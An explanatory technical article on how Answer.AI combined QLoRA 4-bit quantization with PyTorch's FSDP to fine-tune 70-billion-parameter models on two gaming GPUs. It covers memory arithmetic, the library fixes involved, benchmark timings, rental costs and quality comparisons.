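# Answer.AI's FSDP and QLoRA system for fine-tuning 70-billion-parameter models on gaming GPUs

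## What was released and the memory problem it addressed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its knowledge is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 2 70B, for example, has about 70 billion of them. Pretraining is a very large first round of training that starts from random weights. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of new data to fit the model to a task, a subject or a style of answer. For models of this size, both kinds of training normally run on data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) with up to 80GB of memory each, because the weights and working data have to fit in that memory.

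On 6 March 2024 the research lab Answer.AI released open-source code that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer with two gaming GPUs (Nvidia's RTX 3090 or 4090) with 24GB of memory each. The code combines two existing tools. QLoRA shrinks a model to 4 bits per weight and trains small matrices added to it. Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), a library from Meta's PyTorch team, splits a model across several GPUs. Answer.AI built the system with Tim Dettmers of the University of Washington, who led the work on QLoRA, and with Titus von Koeller and Sourab Mangrulkar of Hugging Face, a company that maintains much of the open-source software for language models. In its announcement, *You can now train a 70b language model at home* (2024), Answer.AI called the system its first project and asked users to treat the script as an "alpha/preview release".

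Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, and Eric Ries, creator of the Lean Startup method, had launched Answer.AI three months earlier as a for-profit lab with $10 million from Decibel VC. In *A new old kind of R&D lab*, Howard (2023) wrote that the lab would leave building artificial general intelligence to companies such as OpenAI and work on making good use of existing models, including how best to fine-tune the smaller ones.

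Answer.AI fine-tuned a 70B model on two RTX 3090s, though the announcement's title uses the broader word "train", which a footnote defines as either pretraining or fine-tuning. The announcement's technical companion, *Enabling 70B Finetuning on Consumer GPUs* (Warner, Whitaker and Turgutlu, 2024), uses the narrower term in its title. QLoRA cannot pretrain a model from scratch because it keeps the original weights fixed, and fixed random weights are useless. Someone else must therefore have pretrained the model already. A user can train the matrices QLoRA adds on general text, which is called continued pretraining, but only on top of a finished model.

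### The memory budget

A weight normally takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so 70 billion of them take 140GB. At 4 bits each, they take 35GB, which is still too much for one 24GB card. Splitting them evenly across two cards puts 17.5GB on each and leaves 6.5GB free per card.

Training requires memory for much more than the weights, though. In each step, the GPU runs some examples forward through the model's layers, measures the error, and works backward to find a gradient for every weight, which is how the error would change if that weight changed a little. An optimizer then adjusts the weights. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for each weight from one step to the next. In their NeurIPS slides, also titled *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues count 2 bytes for each weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for the optimizer, or 12 bytes in all. For 70 billion weights, the total is 840GB,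 the memory of 35 gaming cards.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of more than 780GB for a 65-billion-parameter model, based on the same 12 bytes per parameter. *ZeRO* (2019), from which FSDP takes its idea of splitting, counts 16 bytes because many training set-ups also keep a 32-bit master copy of each weight. At 16 bytes, a 70B model needs 1,120GB, the figure Mehta gives in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). Neither count includes activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Their size depends on how long the training examples are and how many the GPU processes at once.

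### Training a small addition to a frozen model

Most of the 840GB goes on gradients and optimizer averages, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) removes nearly all of that. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the pretrained weights and train only a small correction to them. In the notation of the QLoRA paper, a layer that used to compute XW now computes

Y = XW + sXL₁L₂

Here X is the layer's input, W its frozen weight matrix and s a fixed scaling factor. L₁ and L₂ are the new matrices, called adapters. If W has h rows and o columns, L₁ is h by r and L₂ is r by o, where r, the rank, is a small number. For example, a square matrix with 8,192 rows holds 67 million weights, while two adapters of rank 16 together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. One adapter starts as all zeros, so their product is zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

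LoRA freezes the model's weights, so they need no gradients of their own and no optimizer averages. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used it to cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350GB. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights account for nearly all of that 350GB, and LoRA does not shrink them. The QLoRA slides list 154GB for a 70B model under LoRA, of which 140GB is weights.

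### Storing the frozen weights in 4 bits

Quantization reduces the 140GB by replacing each weight with a short code that points to an entry in a fixed list of allowed values. With 4 bits, there are 16 codes. The slides by Dettmers and colleagues give a toy 2-bit example in which the allowed values are −1.0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 and the weights are 10, −3, 5 and 4. The software divides the weights by the largest magnitude, 10, to get 1, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. It then picks the nearest allowed values, 1.0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, and stores only their positions in the list. To recover the weights, it looks up the values and multiplies them by 10, which gives 10, 3, 5 and 5. The first and third weights are exact, the fourth is 25% too high, and the second has the wrong sign.

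The number 10 in this example is the scaling constant, which the software has to store along with the codes. If one constant served a whole matrix, a single very large weight would push all the others into a few codes near zero. QLoRA therefore divides each matrix into blocks of 64 weights and gives each block its own constant.

A model with 4-bit weights can produce text, but it cannot be trained by the ordinary method, which changes each weight in many tiny steps. Each weight is rounded to one of 16 values, so a small change usually rounds back to the same value, and the gradient of the rounding is zero almost everywhere. QLoRA avoids this problem by freezing the 4-bit weights and training only adapters, which it keeps at 16 bits.

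Dettmers and colleagues added refinements to make the 4-bit copy accurate and small. Their number format, 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), is based on the observation that the weights of a trained network mostly follow a bell curve around zero. It spaces its 16 values so that each should receive an equal share of the weights. On a scale that ends at 1, neighbouring values are about 0.08 apart just above zero and about 0.28 apart at the top. The bell-curve assumption holds well, though not perfectly. When the team tested the neurons of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model for normality, 7.5% failed, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

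The constants also take up memory. One 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight, or 4.4GB on a 70B model. Double quantization compresses the constants to 8 bits, in groups of 256 that share one further 32-bit constant. This reduces the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight, or 1.1GB. Split over two gaming cards, the 3.3GB saving is 1.6GB per card, a quarter of the 6.5GB that the weights leave free on each.

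QLoRA stores the model's weights in 4 bits but computes with them in 16. When a layer runs, the software converts its weights back to 16-bit numbers one matrix at a time, so the full 16-bit model is never in memory. The backward pass also converts the weights temporarily, so that it can pass the error signal through them to the adapters. Storing the weights in 4 bits saves memory, but the conversions add some arithmetic.

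The table sets out the budget for 70 billion weights, leaving out activations and scaling constants.

| What the GPUs hold | Bits per weight | Total | Per card, split over two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 96 | 840GB | 420GB |
| LoRA on 16-bit weights | 17.6 | 154GB | 77GB |
| 16-bit weights alone | 16 | 140GB | 70GB |
| QLoRA, adapters at 2.5% of the weights | 5.6 | 49GB | 24.5GB |
| QLoRA, adapters at 1% of the weights | 4.64 | 40.6GB | 20.3GB |
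| 4-bit weights alone | 4 | 35GB | 17.5GB |

For QLoRA, the slides give a total of 5.2 bits per weight, or 46GB, and list two consumer GPUs as sufficient. But the items on the slide (4 bits for the weight, 0.4 for gradients, 0.8 for the optimizer and 0.4 for the adapters) add up to 5.6 bits, or 49GB, which is more than the 48GB on two 24GB cards. Two cards can still be enough because the adapters are usually smaller than the slide implies. Its 0.4 bits correspond to adapters with 2.5% as many parameters as the model, whereas Answer.AI describes them as generally under 1%. At 1%, each card has a little over 3GB left for activations after counting the quantization constants. That margin is thin, and Answer.AI's system also uses CPU offloading, which keeps weights in the computer's main memory until a GPU needs them.

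### Splitting the model across cards

Even at 4 bits, the model needs more than one gaming card. A simple way to divide it is to put the first layers on one card and the later layers on the next, which Hugging Face's software does with a single setting. But each layer takes its input from the one before, so only one card can work at a time. In Answer.AI's example, a 16-bit 70B model is split across eight 24GB cards, with 17.5GB on each, and seven-eighths of the computing power is idle at any moment. A 4-bit model split across two cards also takes up 17.5GB on each, and half the computing power is idle.

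Distributed data parallel training (DDP) keeps every GPU busy by giving each one a complete copy of the model and its own batch of examples. After the backward pass, the GPUs combine their gradients so that all copies change in the same way. Four GPUs can train a 2-billion-parameter model, which takes 4GB at 16 bits, about four times as fast as one. Gaming GPUs don't have enough memory to train a 70B model this way, because a full copy takes 35GB even after quantization.

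FSDP aims for the parallel work of DDP without the full copies. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *PyTorch FSDP*, describe how the library groups a model's layers into units and cuts each unit into equal pieces, one per GPU. With two cards and one layer to a unit, a training step runs like this:

1. Each card holds half of the layer's weights. Just before the forward computation the cards exchange halves, so that both have the whole layer.
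2. Both cards run the layer at the same time, each on its own examples.
3. Each card deletes the half it borrowed, and the process moves on to the next layer.
4. On the backward pass, when the computation comes back to this layer, the cards exchange halves again and work out the gradients.
5. They delete the borrowed halves once more, add their gradients together, and each keeps the part of the sum that belongs to its own half. The optimizer then updates that half only.

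When FSDP is used with QLoRA, the GPUs exchange the frozen weights too, but only the adapters receive gradients and updates. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes the same cycle of gathering and freeing weights, so the mechanism is still current.

On each card, the memory used for weights peaks at the card's share of the model plus the largest unit it has to assemble in full. If a 4-bit 70B model had 80 equal layers, each layer would take about 0.44GB. FSDP allows two gathers at once, so the next layer can arrive while the current one computes. The weights would then peak at around 18GB, well within the card's 24GB.

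FSDP sends more data between the cards than DDP does, 1.5 times as much in ordinary training according to Zhao and colleagues. Mehta derives the ratio by counting passes over data the size of the model. DDP makes two, one to sum the gradients and one to hand the sums back out, while FSDP makes three, gathering the weights twice and distributing the gradients once. The ratio does not apply to QLoRA, because the model's weights are frozen and only the adapters have gradients, so almost all the traffic comes from fetching weights. With two cards, each must fetch the 17.5GB it lacks twice per step, about 35GB in total, compared with 140GB for 16-bit weights. Quantization therefore reduces traffic between the cards as well as memory use. Answer.AI notes that fetching weights ahead of time can hide the transfers completely, but that gaming cards lack the fast links of data-centre machines.

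Before the release, fine-tuning a 70B model on two gaming cards required both QLoRA's 4-bit weights and FSDP's ability to split a model across cards. Dettmers and colleagues had used QLoRA to fine-tune a 65B model on a single 48GB professional card, but according to Answer.AI the weights left room only for short training examples. On a 24GB card, the largest model they fine-tuned had 33 billion parameters. FSDP could split a model of any size, but at 16 bits, each of two cards would have to hold 70GB of a 70B model's weights. Answer.AI's example of a machine with enough memory has four of Nvidia's 80GB H100 cards, 320GB in total, and costs around $150,000. Even that machine would need something like LoRA, because full fine-tuning takes 840GB, or eleven such cards. In late 2023, when Howard and Dettmers began to discuss combining the two tools, FSDP could not yet split weights in the integer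 format that most quantization libraries used.

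## How the two tools were made to work together

Almost everything known about how Answer.AI combined QLoRA with FSDP comes from the people who did it, in two blog posts, a public code review and an interview. These accounts are detailed, but none is an independent test.

In Latent Space's 2024 interview *AI Magic*, Howard called combining FSDP and QLoRA "extremely unpleasant work". He had pieced together what he called version 0.1 before Answer.AI launched. Dettmers told him it was possible and expected it to be easy. Howard found that bitsandbytes, the quantization library behind QLoRA, was research code that Dettmers had written for a paper, with unused branches and several versions of the same function. FSDP had so little documentation that he had to read and step through its source code. Hugging Face's libraries depended on one another so heavily that he struggled to isolate a small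 example.

Howard and von Koeller documented what went wrong when the libraries were used together. Johno Whitaker of Answer.AI wrote a short standalone script that let the team study the problem and test fixes. Howard got a proof of concept running and credits his colleagues, mainly Benjamin Warner and Kerem Turgutlu, with making it work properly.

### Getting 4-bit weights through FSDP

FSDP could split only floating-point numbers, but bitsandbytes, like most quantization libraries, stored its weights as integers, with two 4-bit codes packed into each 8-bit integer. Early in 2024, Warner and von Koeller independently thought of leaving the bytes unchanged and labeling them as the floating-point type that the rest of the model uses. Warner had a prototype within 24 hours.

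The label became a new bitsandbytes setting, quant_storage. If a user sets it to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, each number has room for four codes:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the list of 16 allowed values | 11 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| 4-bit code | 1011 | 0010 | 0111 | 1100 |

The codes laid end to end make 1011001001111100. Read as a bfloat16 number, this is about −0.000000015, which does not correspond to any of the four weights. A matrix of 67 million weights becomes an array of 16.8 million bfloat16 numbers. In *FSDP2 + LoRA kernels*, djsaunde (2025), a developer of the fine-tuning tool Axolotl, printed part of a Llama model stored this way. The values included 8.9 × 10³¹ and −1.5 × 10⁻³⁴.

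The nonsense values are harmless as long as nothing does arithmetic on them, and FSDP only splits the array, sends the pieces and rejoins them. The GPU code in bitsandbytes already read and wrote raw bytes regardless of their labeled type, so it could unpack the codes as before. The setting defaults to the old integer type, so existing programs still work.

FSDP can corrupt the quantized weights if it converts the numbers that store them to another type. In mixed-precision training, the user chooses which type FSDP uses for parameters, and FSDP converts any parameters of a different type. Suppose the codes sit in 32-bit slots, eight to a slot, and FSDP converts each slot to bfloat16. The conversion keeps roughly the first half of the bits and drops the rest, so four of the eight codes are lost. Warner and colleagues warn that this produces effectively random weights. They say quant_storage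 must match FSDP's parameter type. The storage type must be bfloat16 if FSDP works in bfloat16 throughout, or 32-bit if FSDP keeps parameters in 32 bits and PyTorch's separate autocast feature lowers the precision layer by layer. Libraries with a fixed storage type can instead exclude their quantized layers from the conversion.

Once FSDP could move the codes, the team found that it left behind the quantization metadata, which includes the scaling constants and is needed to turn the codes back into weights. bitsandbytes stored this metadata in a Python dictionary attached to each 4-bit parameter. FSDP creates new parameter objects when it splits a model, and it copies tensors but not dictionaries. The team reused a solution that Dettmers and others had in progress, which keeps a second copy of the metadata on the layer and restores it to the parameter when the layer runs.

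FSDP never splits this metadata, so every card needs all of it. For a 70B model with double quantization, the constants take about 1.1GB per card, twice their share in the memory budget above. With adapters at 1% of the model, that leaves about 2.6GB per 24GB card for activations, instead of just over 3GB.

Another fault appeared with CPU offloading, which moves weights repeatedly between main memory and the GPU. bitsandbytes quantized a layer every time it arrived on the GPU. On the second trip, it quantized the packed codes as if they were ordinary weights, which also turned the model into random numbers. Warner found the cause, and the team added a flag that marks a parameter as already quantized.

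Warner and Turgutlu submitted these changes to bitsandbytes together. In *Initial FSDP Support for QLoRA Finetuning*, Warner (posting as warner-benjamin, 2024) reported successful fine-tuning of Llama 2, Mistral and TinyLlama models, with no change in training behaviour when the storage and parameter types matched. Turgutlu ran the library's tests, of which 5,337 passed and two failed. He attributed the failures to unreliable tests because the same tests had passed in earlier runs.

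Von Koeller merged the code on 17 January 2024, and Hugging Face's tests then revealed a conflict with PEFT, the company's library for adding LoRA adapters. To merge a trained adapter into the 4-bit weights, PEFT converts the weights to 16 bits, adds the adapter's correction and creates a new 4-bit parameter with the old one's settings. Those settings now included the "already quantized" flag, so bitsandbytes left the merged weights unquantized and later tried to decode them with the old metadata. Mangrulkar traced the fault and confirmed that a change to PEFT fixed both failing tests. An earlier fix by Howard had failed the same merging tests with a different error, and the maintainers had reverted it.

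### Loading the model and adding the adapters

Even with these changes, the team could not load a quantized model that didn't fit on one GPU, because the loading step put the whole model on a single card. FSDP runs a separate process for each GPU, and by default each process loads its own full copy of the model. For a 70B model on two cards, the two 16-bit copies take 140GB each, or about 280GB of memory in total, before FSDP splits the model.

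FSDP has an option in which only the first process loads the weights and then distributes them. Quantization breaks this option in two ways. If only the first process quantizes the model, only that process has the quantization metadata, which is stored in dictionaries that FSDP cannot send to the others. The weight shapes also no longer match, because the first process holds packed arrays half the original size or smaller while the others are still set up for full-size matrices.

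Warner's solution was to load and quantize the model one layer at a time:

1. Every process builds an empty model on PyTorch's "meta" device, which records the shape of each array but stores no numbers.
2. Every process reads the first layer's 16-bit weights from disk and quantizes them on its own GPU, which creates the metadata there.
3. The first process moves the 4-bit weights to main memory. The others discard theirs and keep only the packed shape and the metadata.
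4. The processes repeat this for each layer, and FSDP then splits the first process's copy among the GPUs.

Each GPU repeats work that a single GPU could have done, but no GPU has to hold the whole model, and only one full set of 4-bit weights (about 35GB) builds up in main memory.

The next step was to add the adapters, but when PEFT version 0.9.0 did this, it moved the quantization metadata to the meta device, where its contents would be lost. Warner's workaround temporarily replaces the metadata's "move" function with one that does nothing, lets PEFT add the adapters, and then restores the original function. Turgutlu also wrote a separate implementation of LoRA that avoids the problem. The team also had to skip PEFT's usual preparation step for quantized models because it converts everything not stored as 8-bit integers to 32-bit numbers, which under the new labels would include the quantized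 weights. Hugging Face later added instructions to PEFT's documentation for fine-tuning a 70B Llama model on two 24GB GPUs.

The last obstacle was how FSDP groups, or "wraps", layers into the units it splits and gathers. According to PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024), the original FSDP flattens each unit's arrays, joins them into one long array and cuts that into pieces. All the numbers in a unit must therefore share one floating-point type, and they must be either all trainable or all frozen. A QLoRA layer breaks the second rule because it contains both trainable adapters and frozen weights.

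The team took a wrapping policy from Llama-Recipes, Meta's example code for fine-tuning Llama models, which already combined FSDP with ordinary LoRA. The policy makes each of the model's main layers one unit but gives every adapter matrix its own unit. Warner and colleagues suggest at least a million parameters per unit as a rule of thumb, but a rank-16 adapter matrix for a layer 8,192 wide has only about 131,000. The rule about types is another reason to choose quant_storage carefully. If the 4-bit weights are stored as the same type as the layer's unquantized parts, they can share a unit. Otherwise, each 4-bit matrix needs its own.

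With all this in place, the team fine-tuned a 70B model on two RTX 3090s for the first time.

### Three borrowed techniques

That run also used three existing ways to save memory. One of them, gradient checkpointing, keeps only some activations, such as each layer's input, and recomputes the rest layer by layer during the backward pass. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers and represents each token (a word or part of one) as 8,192 numbers, the layer inputs for a 1,024-token example take about 1.3GB at 16 bits. Recomputing the other activations adds roughly one forward pass to each step.

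For a 4-bit 70B model, CPU offloading cuts the weights on each card from around 18GB to about 1GB, enough for the current layer and the next. This leaves far more room for long examples or larger batches, but the system has to move the weights repeatedly between main memory and the GPU. In *You can now train a 70b language model at home*, Answer.AI called offloading "absolutely necessary" on gaming hardware because of the slow links between the cards, although going by memory alone, the model barely fits without it.

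Flash Attention 2 handles the part of a language model that compares every token with every other. A straightforward implementation writes all the comparisons to GPU memory as a table. For a 4,096-token example, each table has 16.8 million entries, and the 64 tables in one layer of Llama 2 70B take up about 2.1GB in total at 16 bits. Flash Attention computes the table in small tiles and never stores the whole table. Howard told Latent Space that Warner also had to find out why Flash Attention had stopped working with some models in a new version of Transformers, Hugging Face's model library. An accidental change to the library had broken it.

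### The memory problem that led to HQQ

Howard had benchmarked the original Llama-Recipes on a range of GPUs, and Turgutlu built a benchmarking system for the new code. When the team compared the results, they found that the new system used more memory than it should, and they could not reach the example lengths or batch sizes they had hoped for. The cause was in bitsandbytes, and the problem occurred even without FSDP. As examples grew longer, memory use rose more than proportionally, until a quantized model needed more memory than an unquantized one. Other users had already noticed the problem, and Answer.AI released the system without fixing it.

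A likely fix came four months later, in version 0.43.2 of bitsandbytes. The July 2024 release notes describe a bug that set aside memory for activations that frozen weights do not need. For a 70B model, the developers expected the correction to save 10.1GB per 1,024-token example. But their figures for longer examples rise in direct proportion to length, which doesn't quite match the faster growth Answer.AI described, so the bug may explain only part of that growth.

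In the meantime, the problem had led the team to ask Daniel Han, who develops the fine-tuning software Unsloth, which other projects they should look at. He suggested half-quadratic quantization (HQQ), from Mobius Labs. Bitsandbytes assumes that a model's weights follow a bell curve, which makes quantization almost instant but less accurate where the weights don't fit the curve. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ instead run sample text through the model and adjust the quantization accordingly, which can take hours or days, and a poor choice of sample text can bias the result. HQQ needs no sample text. Answer.AI described it in its announcement as 50 times faster than GPTQ on a 70B model and more accurate, but gave no measurements.

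Turgutlu had HQQ working with FSDP within days. The same approach of giving the packed codes a floating-point label applies, but HQQ's decoding software still requires integers. HQQ therefore switches the label to floating point after quantizing and back to integer just before decoding, using a PyTorch function that changes the label without changing the bytes. bitsandbytes doesn't need to switch back because its GPU code works regardless of the label. HQQ did not need the metadata or double-quantization-on-arrival fixes. At release, it used a single type for both storage and computation, which ruled out some of FSDP's mixed-precision settings.

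### FSDP2

PyTorch has since rewritten FSDP as FSDP2, which splits each parameter separately instead of flattening a whole unit into one array. This makes it less strict about mixing frozen and trainable parameters. In *TorchTitan*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that FSDP2 used 7% less memory per GPU and ran 1.5% faster than the original on Llama 2 7B.

The rewrite brought back the metadata problem. In November 2024 the developer mreso (2024) showed in *FSDP2 integration* that when PyTorch splits a bitsandbytes 4-bit parameter in two, as FSDP2 does, the halves are plain arrays with no metadata. Von Koeller called the fault a high priority but said the maintainers were busy with more important work, and invited others to contribute a fix. The following summer djsaunde found that Axolotl's combination of FSDP2 and QLoRA had been failing silently, saving little or no memory. Axolotl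 adopted a patch in August 2025, and bitsandbytes listed FSDP2 compatibility as a highlight of version 0.47.0 the same month.

Combining the two tools could still cause problems. In December 2025 a developer wrote in *Making FSDP2 and QLoRA Work Together* that an attempt to train Llama 3.1 8B on two GPUs had stopped with the error "Cannot flatten integer dtype tensors". The developer blamed the metadata, but the message points to the older problem of integer storage. The script loaded a model that someone else had already quantized, and its weights may still have been stored as integers despite the script's floating-point setting. The developer worked around the error by making FSDP2 ignore the 4-bit weights, so each card held a full copy of them and only the adapters were split. This takes about 4GB of memory per card for an 8B model, but a full copy of a 70B model does not fit on a gaming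 card. CPU offloading also failed.

Accelerate, the Hugging Face library that sets up multi-GPU training, adopted the same workaround in April 2026 for users who leave the storage type at its integer default, because the default settings crashed under FSDP2. The contributor, roycho96 (2026), in *[FSDP2] Auto-exclude non-floating frozen Params4bit from fully_shard to prevent QLoRA crash*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on one GPU with each storage type and got almost identical average errors, 1.1001 and 1.1003. roycho96 confirmed to a reviewer that each GPU would now hold all the base weights rather than a share of them, and that models of 70B and above still need bfloat16 storage.

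The setting that Warner and von Koeller devised in 2024 therefore remains the way to split a large 4-bit model, and bitsandbytes' *FSDP-QLoRA* guide still recommends it. There is less evidence that it works at full size under FSDP2, because djsaunde tested Axolotl's patch on a model with 1 billion parameters, not 70 billion.

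## What the benchmarks show about memory, speed, cost and quality

Answer.AI had planned to include benchmarks in its announcement but postponed them because it was still improving the code every few days. *Benchmarking QLoRA+FSDP* (Whitaker, Warner and Turgutlu, 2024), a document in the project's repository, reports runs from February and March 2024. Most runs trained a model on 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens in all. The samples were dummy data, which let the team fix their length. Dummy data is enough to measure time and memory, but not how well a model learns. The tables give a single time for each setting, so differences of one or two percent may be due to chance.

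### Llama 2 70B on two gaming cards

The team trained the 70B model on two home-style machines, each with 128GB of main memory. Whitaker's computer had two RTX 3090s, limited to 280 watts each, on an older motherboard with slow connections. The other machine had two RTX 4090s on a workstation motherboard with full-speed connections to both.

| | Two RTX 3090s | Two RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 1,024 samples | 11,795 seconds (3h 17m) | 4,399 seconds (1h 13m) |
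| Tokens per second | 178 | 477 |
| Time for 10,000 such samples | 32 hours | 12 hours |
| Peak memory per card | 14.92GiB | 14.92GiB |

A GiB is about 1.07GB, so the peak was 16GB per card. That is less than the 17.5GB that half of the 4-bit weights should take up, because both runs used CPU offloading, which kept the weights in main memory. At two samples per card, the layer inputs that gradient checkpointing keeps take about 5.4GB, and the weights of the current and next layers take about 1GB. The other 9 or 10GB presumably went to recomputed activations, the model's output scores and memory that PyTorch reserved but didn't use, which the tables include.

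Every 70B run the team reports on two 24GB cards used offloading, including one on a pair of rented A5000s (24GB professional cards). The benchmarks therefore don't show a 70B model training within 48GB of GPU memory alone. The team did train one without offloading on four A5000s, with a batch size of one per card.

Results for smaller models suggest why two cards were not enough. A 4-bit 7B model took 3.72GiB on each of two cards before training began, although its weights alone should take 1.75GB. The team attributes the difference to adapters, reserved memory and parts of the model kept at higher precision. Yi 34B, whose 4-bit weights take about 8.5GB per card, peaked at 23.05GiB with two samples per card. A 70B model would need 9GB more than Yi 34B on each card for its weights.

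Offloading shifts memory demand from the graphics cards to the computer's main memory. Whitaker's first attempt at 70B crashed when the 128GB of main memory filled up at the start of training. Adding a 10GB swap file, disk space that the computer treats as extra memory, got the run past this spike. Answer.AI's README reports just over 128GB for its own 70B example, although the samples are only 512 tokens long. It recommends 10 to 20GB of swap for anyone with exactly 128GB. The "regular desktop computer" in the announcement therefore needs an unusual amount of main memory as well as two graphics cards.

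### Links between the cards

Without offloading, each card must fetch 35GB of weights in every training step of a 4-bit 70B model. Offloading doubles this amount because each card must also fetch its own half of the model from main memory. A step of four samples took 46 seconds on the 3090s and 17 seconds on the 4090s.

Each step transfers the same amount of data regardless of how many samples it processes, so larger batches transfer less data per sample. On the 3090s, going from one sample per card to ten cut the time for a 7B QLoRA run from 1,564 seconds to 936.

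A 7B model fits on one card, so the team could compare splitting it across cards with giving each card a full copy, as DDP does. The table shows each method's fastest time without offloading, in seconds.

| Llama 2 7B | Two RTX 3090s | Two RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, full copy on each card | 881 | 437 |
| LoRA, split with FSDP | 1,199 | 481 |
| QLoRA, full copy on each card | 875 | 450 |
| QLoRA, split with FSDP | 936 | 466 |

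Keeping a full copy of the model on each card was faster in every test because the cards had to exchange only the adapters' gradients. Splitting the model with FSDP slowed 16-bit LoRA by 36% on the 3090s but by only 10% on the better-connected 4090s. QLoRA, which has a quarter as much weight data to send, slowed by 7% on the 3090s and 4% on the 4090s. FSDP is worth using when a full copy doesn't fit on a card or leaves too little room for samples.

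The 7B results suggest that the 4090s' advantage over the 3090s comes more from the cards themselves than from their faster connections, which Whitaker and colleagues had expected to be the main cause. When each card held a full copy of the model, so that the connections hardly mattered, the 4090s were 1.9 times as fast on QLoRA. On the 70B model they were 2.7 times as fast, which leaves a factor of about 1.4 for the connections. The team recommends NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between cards, for two 3090s on an ordinary motherboard, and a workstation motherboard for two 4090s, which don't support NVLink.

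Whether offloading slows training also depends on the machine. For Yi 34B, offloading freed enough GPU memory to double the batch, and the run finished slightly sooner on the 3090s (4,830 seconds against 5,041) and in almost the same time on the 4090s. On four or eight A5000s, training with offloading was slower even with the batch doubled. On one cloud machine with slow memory and a weak processor, offloading made training several times slower.

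The team advises starting with a full copy of the model on each card and no memory-saving options, then adding the options one at a time until the run fits. The order is gradient checkpointing, splitting the gradients and optimizer data, splitting the weights, and offloading. Once a run works with one sample per card, the team recommends raising the batch size. With offloading, two 4090s could train Mistral 7B on samples of 24,576 tokens, but not at the model's full 32,000-token limit.

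### What the same job costs on rented hardware

The team also timed the 1,024-sample 70B job on nine rented configurations and estimated the cost from advertised prices. Four of them show the range:

| Rented cards | CPU offloading | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two A5000s, 24GB | Yes | 9,688 seconds (2h 41m) | $2.37–4.14 |
| Eight A5000s, 24GB | No | 2,613 seconds (44m) | $2.55–4.47 |
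| Four A100s, 40GB | No | 1,266 seconds (21m) | $2.53–2.90 |
| Four H100s, 80GB | No | 667 seconds (11m) | $3.48–3.53 |

The time for the eight A5000s is 16 minutes in the document's text but 44 minutes in its table. Only the 44 minutes fits the text's statement that they are about 4.6 times as fast as the two 3090s.

Across all nine configurations, the job cost between about $2.40 and $5.20. Faster cards cost more per hour but finished sooner, so renting data-centre cards saved hours for about the same price. The team's table doesn't include two rented 3090s, but at the $0.60 an hour quoted in *You can now train a 70b language model at home*, they would cost about $2 if they ran as fast as Whitaker's. Marie (2024), in *Multi-GPU Fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 70B with FSDP and QLoRA*, rented a pair for $0.66 an hour and fine-tuned the newer Llama 3.1 70B on them. People who already own the cards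 pay mostly for electricity. At the power levels the team recorded, 10,000 samples would use up to 18 kilowatt-hours on the two 3090s and 9 on the two 4090s, not counting the rest of the computer.

On the four H100s, computation replaced data transfer as the limit on speed. Neither raising the batch from 8 to 12 samples per card nor replacing QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA made much difference, because the transfers took place while the cards were calculating. On the cheaper configurations, QLoRA with FSDP was the fastest option or the only one that worked.

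The near-equal costs depend on the provider. Schmid (2024), in *Efficiently fine-tune Llama 3 with PyTorch FSDP and Q-Lora*, fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on an Amazon machine with four 24GB A10G cards, using 127GB of main memory for offloading. Three passes through 10,000 examples took 45 hours and cost $255. Schmid estimated that the same job would take about 1.25 hours on four H100s and cost $25 to $50, about a fifth to a tenth as much. The A10Gs cost about $1.42 per card-hour, two to three times the A5000 prices behind the team's estimates, and offloading also slowed the training. Schmid also found that about an hour of training, at around $5, was enough for first results.

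### How well QLoRA learns

None of these runs tested the quality of the resulting 70B model, so the evidence for its quality comes from other tests of QLoRA. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that QLoRA matches full 16-bit fine-tuning, but they compared the two directly only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. On a 3B model trained to follow written instructions, QLoRA scored 55.3 for overlap with the reference answers, against 54.9 for the team's own full fine-tuning run. At 11 billion parameters, QLoRA scored 60.9, against an earlier published score of 62.0 for full fine-tuning.

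For larger models, "QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" compared QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. This comparison isolates the effect of 4-bit storage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models from 7B to 65B averaged 53.1 with QLoRA and 53.0 with 16-bit LoRA. This is good evidence that quantization does little damage, but MMLU is a weak test of how much a model learned from fine-tuning. The 65B model scored 63.4 without fine-tuning and between 61.8 and 63.9 after it. The paper acknowledges that it did not establish that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning at 33B and 65B.

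Answer.AI ran its own quality test in April 2024, on a much smaller model, and the result was less favourable to QLoRA. Turgutlu (2024), in *Efficient finetuning of Llama 3 with FSDP QDoRA*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Orca-Math, a collection of about 200,000 school word problems with answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the share of 500 held-out problems for which the model's final number exactly matched the reference answer. The model scored 0.08 without fine-tuning, when given five worked examples in the prompt.

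| Method | 10,000 training samples | 100,000 training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.182 | 0.26 |
| Full fine-tuning, then quantized to 4 bits | 0.14 | 0.168 |
| QLoRA | 0.098 | 0.118 |
| QDoRA | 0.176 | 0.312 |

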